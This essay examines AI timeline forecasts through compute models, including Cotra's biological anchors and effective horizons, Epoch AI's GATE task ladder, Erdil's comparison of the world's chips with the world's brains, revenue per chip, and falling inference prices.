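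Besiroglu, Erdil's co-founder at Mechanize, told Patel that agency may look simple in hindsight, as reasoning now does, even if it takes years of work on training methods and hardware. Both men named results that would make them expect faster progress. Erdil wanted to see models get much better at Pokémon, and said games without a published walkthrough would impress him more. Besiroglu proposed an unfamiliar game released after the model's training ended. Claude has since finished Pokémon Red and FireRed, but players had published walkthroughs of both long before.

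## Models of how much compute each task needs

Erdil's rule predicts which tasks AI will take over first, but not how much compute each one needs. Ajeya Cotra made the best-known attempt to estimate this in 2020, when the most advanced language model, GPT-3, had taken about 1e23 FLOP to train. In 2025 Epoch AI published GATE, which gives every task its own training and inference compute requirements, and Erdil compared the world's AI chips with the world's brains. All three use Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power, and GATE takes one of its main inputs from Cotra, so agreement among them would be only weak evidence that they are right.

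### The cost of a lesson

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much compute it would take to train a "transformative" model, one that could make the economy grow about ten times as fast. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* explains that this approach treats compute as a key bottleneck on AI progress. The main formula multiplies three quantities:

training FLOP = compute per second × seconds of experience per lesson × number of lessons

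Cotra assumed that a model working at human speed would use 1e16 FLOP/s. This is ten times her central estimate for the brain, to allow for AI designs still being crude.

The number of seconds per lesson is called the effective horizon. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes a definition of it as how much data a model must process, on average, before it is clear whether a small change has made the model better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at every word, so its effective horizon can be a second or less. A model learning to run a company might need months of trading to show whether a change had helped.

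The number of lessons grows with the size of the model. For a model with P parameters, the estimate is about 1,700 × P^0.8. Cotra expected a transformative model to have about 3e14 parameters, which gives 6.5e14 lessons. A month of 30 days has 2,592,000 seconds, so going from one-second to one-month lessons multiplies the bill by about 2.6 million:

- One second per lesson: 1e16 × 1 × 6.5e14 = 6.5e30 FLOP
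- One month per lesson: 1e16 × 2.6 million × 6.5e14 = 1.7e37 FLOP

The horizon was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. She considered any horizon from one second to several years plausible, and divided that span into three ranges.

| Effective horizon | Range | Middle value | Median training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 1e31 |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 3e34 |
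| Long | 8.8 hours to 32 years | 1 year | 1e38 |

For the middle horizons, these medians are up to 20 times lower than the formula's results because they combine a range of values for every input. She also used cruder anchors. One based on the compute of a human childhood gave about 1e27 FLOP, and one based on the compute of all animal evolution gave about 1e41 FLOP.

The argument for a long horizon starts from how quickly people learn. AlphaStar trained on far more StarCraft than any person could play, while a professional needs a few years of practice. Cotra thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, and that developers would have to train it specifically for this. Evolution probably selected animals for learning ability over whole generations, so a single training example for that ability might span months or years.

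As a smaller example, suppose developers want a model that masters an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person, and each lesson is an hour of play. If the model has 3 billion parameters and runs at 1e11 FLOP/s, the formula gives about 2e25 FLOP, which Cotra priced at $200 million in 2020. That is twice the compute used in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's first round of training, even though DeepSeek-V4-Pro has far more parameters.

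Cotra also gave reasons why the horizon might be much shorter. People can grade single steps instead of waiting for the outcome, as parents praise a child for doing homework. A model can learn short steps of reasoning and string them together. Some long-term behaviour may be simple enough to learn from a few examples. OpenAI's Dota program beat professionals even though it was excellent only at fast combat and its strategy over the whole game was mediocre.

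She tried to quantify such a mixture. Suppose a share q of the training goes to one-second skills, the same share of what is left goes to ten-second skills, and so on up to skills that take 32 years. The average horizon is then 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. Nobody knows q, and the training compute differs by a factor of about 150,000 between those two values.

### Why training cost so much less

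The formula's estimate of the number of lessons was reasonable for models that learn one token at a time. It gives about 1e13 lessons for a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek trained that model on 3.3e13 tokens, about three times as many.

Developers could not use nearly as many lessons if each one were an attempt at a task in which the model writes a million tokens. Writing the tokens takes 1e17 FLOP and training on them takes another 3e17, so 1e13 of these lessons would need 4e30 FLOP, or 400,000 times as much as DeepSeek's first round of training. A million of them would need only 4e23 FLOP, or 4% of that round. Developers therefore build most of a model's knowledge with one-token lessons, which take little compute each, and then add a much smaller number of long lessons through reinforcement learning.

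This works only if a model can learn long-horizon behaviour from relatively few long training episodes. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) tested a simple version of this in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*. Their program labelled handwritten digits and received a point immediately after each correct label. The digits came in random order, so no label affected which digit came next.

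They then made the problem artificially long. With a horizon of 1, the learning method credits each point to the choice that earned it. With a horizon of 256, it spreads the credit over roughly the last 256 choices, almost all of them irrelevant. The useful signal is still there, but with more noise around it. Their mathematics predicts that the variance of each training update, a measure of the noise, is approximately:

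A + B × (h + 1/h − 2)

Here h is the horizon, A is the noise inherent in the task, and B reflects credit given to the wrong choices. At h = 1 the B term is zero. Averaging over more examples reduces the noise, so the number of examples needed to reach a given accuracy should be roughly a + b × h, where a and b are constants.

Hilton and colleagues counted how many examples each model needed to reach 99% accuracy at horizons from 1 to 256. The counts followed the predicted straight line closely, though less closely for short horizons and larger models.

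A large fixed part can greatly reduce how much the training requirement grows with a task's horizon. Suppose a task needs 1 million examples plus one more for each second of horizon. Lengthening the horizon from one second to one month, a factor of 2.6 million, then raises the total from 1 million to 3.6 million examples, a factor of only 3.6. If the fixed and horizon-dependent parts were equal at one second, the same change would multiply the total by 1.3 million, half the increase in Cotra's model.

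For a language model, the fixed part plausibly includes grammar, facts, programming and most of the other things it learns from text. It doesn't have to relearn these for longer tasks. The experiment shows how the compute needed could shrink but doesn't measure a and b for real work. Labelling digits also requires no exploration, whereas a program learning to run a company might never find a good strategy. Hilton and colleagues found much larger differences between real environments. A Dota 2 model needed about 2,000 times as much training as a digit model of the same size, and they suspect that delayed rewards explain much of this.

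*Elastic Horizon* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, builds on their result. It proposes adjusting the length of an agent's practice to its ability, instead of always allowing the maximum, which would save compute while the agent's ability is low. But *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that predictable laws do not exist for every environment. In its experiments, raw game scores did not extrapolate to larger training runs, though a rating similar to Elo did. A formula fitted to handwritten digits is therefore a poor guide to how much compute an agent would need to learn a year-long task.

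Developers may also have avoided only part of the compute needed for training on long tasks. Agents can now do some software tasks that take a person a week, but they still struggle to run a shop for a year and can lose a skill when they delete a note. Cotra expected training on long tasks to teach models to learn new skills as efficiently as a person does, and no model can do that yet.

### What the forecast got wrong

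Cotra's forecast put human-level AI in the 2050s, which now looks late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes this mainly to a different input, how fast algorithms improve. Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6 times a year, but it grew 10.7 times a year. Over six years, the gap compounds to a factor of nearly 700. She based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one paper about image classifiers, and had written that she spent less time on that estimate than on the other parts of the model. With the measured growth rates, a later version of the model predicts human-level AI in 2030.

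Astral Codex Ten also seems to go too far in arguing that the choice of horizon hardly matters by comparison. The short and long medians are seven powers of ten apart, a gap that takes about 13 years to cross at the growth Cotra expected and 7 at the actual rate. METR's results don't rule out the shortest horizon either, although the post treats them as doing so because AI can now do tasks much longer than a few seconds. METR measures the length of task a model can complete, while Cotra's horizon measures how much experience goes into one lesson, so a model can learn mostly from one-token lessons and still finish a task that takes a person a day.

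### A ladder of tasks

Epoch AI's model, described in *GATE* (2025), arranges all the tasks in the economy on a scale from 0 to 1, with the easiest to automate at 0. AI moves up the scale as effective compute grows. Between a lower threshold C₀ and an upper threshold T, the share of tasks AI can do is:

share = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log C − log C₀) / (log T − log C₀)

C is the effective compute of the largest training run, increased to allow for extra inference. By default, T is 10^36.5, or about 3e36 FLOP, and C₀ is about 3.6e30 FLOP. The share of tasks automated is 10% below C₀ and 100% above T. In between, every tenfold increase in compute automates another 15% of tasks, so the share reaches half at about 1.6e33 FLOP.

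Inference has its own formula. To replace one worker for a year on the task at position i, AI needs:

10^(γ₀ + γ₁ × i) × (penalty for too little training)

The defaults are γ₀ = 15 and γ₁ = 9, so the easiest task takes 1e15 FLOP a year and the hardest takes 1e24. The penalty is 1 if the model has enough training for the task. Otherwise it is the square of the ratio of necessary training to actual training, so a model with a tenth of the necessary training needs 100 times as much inference.

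The table follows an easy task at 0.2 and a hard one at 0.9. One H100 running all year performs about 3e22 FLOP.

| | Easy task (0.2) | Hard task (0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Training needed to avoid the penalty | 1.7e31 | 7e35 |
| Inference per worker-year, enough training | 6e16 | 1.3e23 |
| Chips per worker | One H100 replaces 500,000 workers | 4 H100s |
| Inference per worker-year, model trained with 1e34 | 6e16 | 6e26 |
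| Chips per worker, model trained with 1e34 | One H100 replaces 500,000 workers | 19,000 H100s |

At $30,000 a chip, the hard task needs $120,000 of hardware per worker if the model is big enough. The smaller model could also do the task, but it would need $570 million of hardware per worker, so nobody would use it. *GATE* also caps the extra inference at a factor of 100,000, which can make up for a training run at most about 300 times too small, so a model trained with less than 2e33 FLOP can't do the hard task at all. The AI Futures Project describes a study with a similar result, in which people usually did better on a hard task when they spent more time on it, but an AI's score levelled off once the task was beyond its horizon.

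### Which inputs come from data

Some of the model's inputs rest on measurements, but the most important ones are guesses.

| Input | Default | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of an H100 | 1e15 FLOP/s | Manufacturer's specification |
| Largest training run, start of 2025 | 5e25 FLOP | Estimated from hardware and benchmark scores |
| Inference for the easiest task | 1e15 FLOP a year | An early neural network reading 20 characters a second |
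| Exchange of inference for training | 100 to 10 | Studies that found between 10 to 10 and 100 to 10 |
| Share of tasks already automated | 10% | Inferred from spending on chips and from labour data |
| Inference for the hardest task | 1e24 FLOP a year | Carlsmith's brain estimate, raised 10 to 100 times |
| Training for all tasks (T) | 10^36.5 FLOP | Cotra's estimate |
| Start of new automation (C₀) | 3.6e30 FLOP | Judgment, based on weak evidence |

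Epoch AI calculates C₀ from the distance, in powers of ten, between the largest training run and T. The paper gives the fraction used in this calculation as both 0.55 and 0.52, and the threshold above follows from 0.55. *GATE* also assumes a straight line between the thresholds to keep the model simple.

The result depends heavily on the guesses. If effective compute grows 10.7 times a year from the start of 2025, the largest training run reaches about 6e27 by the end of 2026, and extra inference can raise that to 1.8e30. With the default T, this is just below C₀, so AI can still do only 10% of tasks and new automation begins in spring 2027. With T at 1e33, the low end of Epoch AI's range, AI can already do 39% of tasks. Both values of T are allowed, and it is impossible to tell which is right from data on chips or training runs.

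The formulas are also hard to test on a real task, because nobody knows where the task belongs on the scale. Claude Opus 4.8 used roughly 6e17 FLOP on office tasks that take a person 1.6 hours, equivalent to 3e21 FLOP for a full year of continuous work. That fits either a hard task, at position 0.72, done by a model with plenty of training, or an easy task, at about 0.17, done by a model with so little training that it needs the maximum extra inference. The second reading is closer to the size of today's training runs, but the formula gives no independent way to choose between them.

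The scale has only one dimension, so more compute always makes it possible to automate the next task in line. *GATE* acknowledges that it leaves out the supply of data and the differences between manual and cognitive work. Those differences explain many of the surprises in the order of automation. The model can help show how spending on chips affects the economy, but it can't predict whether AI will do plumbing before accounting, because the user has to supply that order as an input.

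### An advantage that shrinks

Erdil (2025) argues in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* that AI's advantage over people shrinks with each new kind of task it takes on. Computers may be billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but they are only about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at the kind of research done by Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that searches the web and writes reports. He attributes this to Moravec's paradox, with the remaining tasks increasingly being ones for which the brain has good algorithms.

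Some newer results fit this. GPT-6 Astra was only about twice as fast as a skilled person at long office tasks, and it left many of them partly undone. On the same kind of work, Opus 4.8 also used about a tenth as much computation as a person, if the brain runs at 1e15 FLOP/s. Claude was much slower than a person at controlling a robot arm.

Research mathematics does not fit this pattern. It is one of the latest tasks AI has taken on, yet OpenAI's agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem within days, and most of the October results took only hours. Erdil could reply that evolution did little to prepare people for advanced mathematics. His explanation would then hold, but the advantage would depend on the kind of task rather than on how late AI learned it.

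### The world's chips and the world's brains

Erdil concludes from the shrinking advantage that AI will at first need at least as much inference compute as the people it replaces. It is therefore natural to expect the automation of all remote work when the world's AI chips match the computing power of the world's human brains. Eight billion brains at 1e15 FLOP/s each come to 8e24 FLOP/s. All of Nvidia's data-centre chips had about 4e21 FLOP/s at the end of 2024.

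He then projected that in 20 years, if chips keep improving at the present rate, a dollar will buy about 3e20 FLOP. Spending $10 trillion a year would then buy 3e33 FLOP a year, or 1e26 FLOP/s, about 12 times the total for all brains. He therefore gave a median estimate of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work, with a 30% chance that it happens within ten.

Epoch AI estimates that raw compute grew 2.6 times in the year to November 2026. If it has grown at that rate since the end of 2024, the total is now roughly 2.5e22 FLOP/s.

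| | End of 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, FLOP/s | 4e21 | 2.5e22 |
| H100 equivalents | 4 million | 25 million |
| All human brains, FLOP/s | 8e24 | 8e24 |
| Chips as a share of brains | 0.05% | 0.3% |

The stock of AI chips would have to grow another 320-fold to match all human brains. If it grew 2.6-fold a year, that would take six years, until late 2032, more than a decade before the end of Erdil's 20 years. Growth would probably slow before then because of the cost. Eight billion H100s at $30,000 each would cost $240 trillion, more than twice the world's annual output. If the cost of computation falls by about a fifth each year, close to the trend Epoch AI uses in GATE, the same capacity would still cost more than $30 trillion in 2032, which investors would pay only if AI were already earning trillions of dollars.

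The comparison with all brains may also set the bar too high, because it includes children, farmers and people who are asleep, none of whom are doing remote work. Suppose a billion people each do remote work for 2,000 hours a year. On average, about 230 million of them are working at any moment, and their brains perform 2.3e23 FLOP/s. Today's chips can perform 11% of that, and would catch up in early 2029 at the same growth rate. But chips rarely run at full speed, and they also have to train models. Changing the brain estimate to 1e14 or 1e16 FLOP/s would move any of these dates by about two and a half years.

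### Revenue per chip

As a check, Erdil estimated annual revenue per AI chip. In early 2025 the AI industry had annual revenue in the low tens of billions of dollars and a few million H100 equivalents, or about $10,000 per chip. That was close to the world's economic output per person, and it had barely changed since ChatGPT's release, although models had become far more capable. He took this as evidence that AI was not yet much more productive than a typical worker with the same computing power.

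At $10,000 per chip, 25 million H100 equivalents would bring in $250 billion a year. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026) reports that Anthropic earned $17 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of $68 billion. For revenue per chip to have stayed at $10,000, the rest of the industry would have to earn about $180 billion a year. A tenfold rise to $100,000 per chip would require $2.5 trillion, about five times Nvidia's annual revenue, so revenue per chip has probably not grown nearly tenfold.

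The figure is a weak measure of productivity, however. A chip that earns $10,000 a year earns $1.14 an hour, which is roughly what it costs to own and run one. Competition pushes the price of a chip's time towards its cost, regardless of how much the customer gains. A company that pays a few dollars for an agent to find a bug, and would have paid a programmer $500, keeps the difference, which doesn't show up in the AI industry's revenue.

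Erdil's forecast of slowing growth has done worse so far. He estimated that full automation of remote work would be worth about $20 trillion a year in wages, and asked when Nvidia's revenue would reach that level. It would take seven to eight years if revenue kept growing exponentially, but centuries if annualized revenue kept rising by $20 billion each quarter, as it had since 2023. He expected something in between. According to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), quarterly revenue has since doubled in a year to $115.8 billion. Annualized revenue thus rose by an average of nearly $60 billion each quarter, three times the earlier linear pace. If it kept doubling every year for another five and a half years, it would reach $20 trillion in 2032, the same year as in his exponential extrapolation.

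### Falling prices and idle chips

The shrinking advantage applies to what AI costs when it first learns a task, and that cost can fall quickly afterwards. Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) tracked the price of the cheapest model that reached a given score on several benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year. For other scores and benchmarks, prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year. The fastest declines were measured over the shortest and most recent periods.

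At such rates, an agent that starts out more expensive than a person soon matches the person's cost. If an agent costs $1,000 for a task that a person does for $100, a ninefold annual drop in price closes the gap in about a year. A 40-fold annual drop closes it in seven and a half months, and a 900-fold drop in about four. Erdil's claim would then hold for each new task in its first year, but not for most of the tasks AI already does.

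But these prices are for answering benchmark questions, and developers can train small, cheap models to do that well. The price of a token can also fall while an agent uses more tokens on each task. The cost of running a shop for a year, or of designing a useful experiment, may fall much more slowly. The unequal declines also conflict with GATE, where better software cuts the cost of every task by the same factor.

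All these models count only arithmetic, but memory speed is often what limits a chip during inference. To write one token, DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters, which the chips have to fetch from memory. At one byte each, that is 49 gigabytes. An H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes a second, according to Nvidia's specification, so a single chip would need 15 milliseconds to read them all. The arithmetic takes only 0.1 milliseconds at full speed. A system that served one user at a time would therefore leave its processors idle more than 99% of the time.

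Companies avoid most of this waste by serving many users at once, so that each parameter fetched from memory helps to write many tokens. This makes tokens cheaper, but every user waits longer. A company that wants a very fast agent has to put fewer users on each chip and pay more per token, even though the number of FLOP is the same. Agents on long tasks are harder to serve together because each has its own record of earlier work, which the chips have to read from memory for every new token. Two tasks that need the same number of FLOP can therefore cost very different amounts.

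Memory, networks and software can also improve faster than arithmetic. Epoch AI puts growth in the world's capacity to run agents at a factor of 4.6 a year. If the chips' useful capacity kept growing at that rate, it would grow by the remaining factor of 320 in just under four years instead of six.
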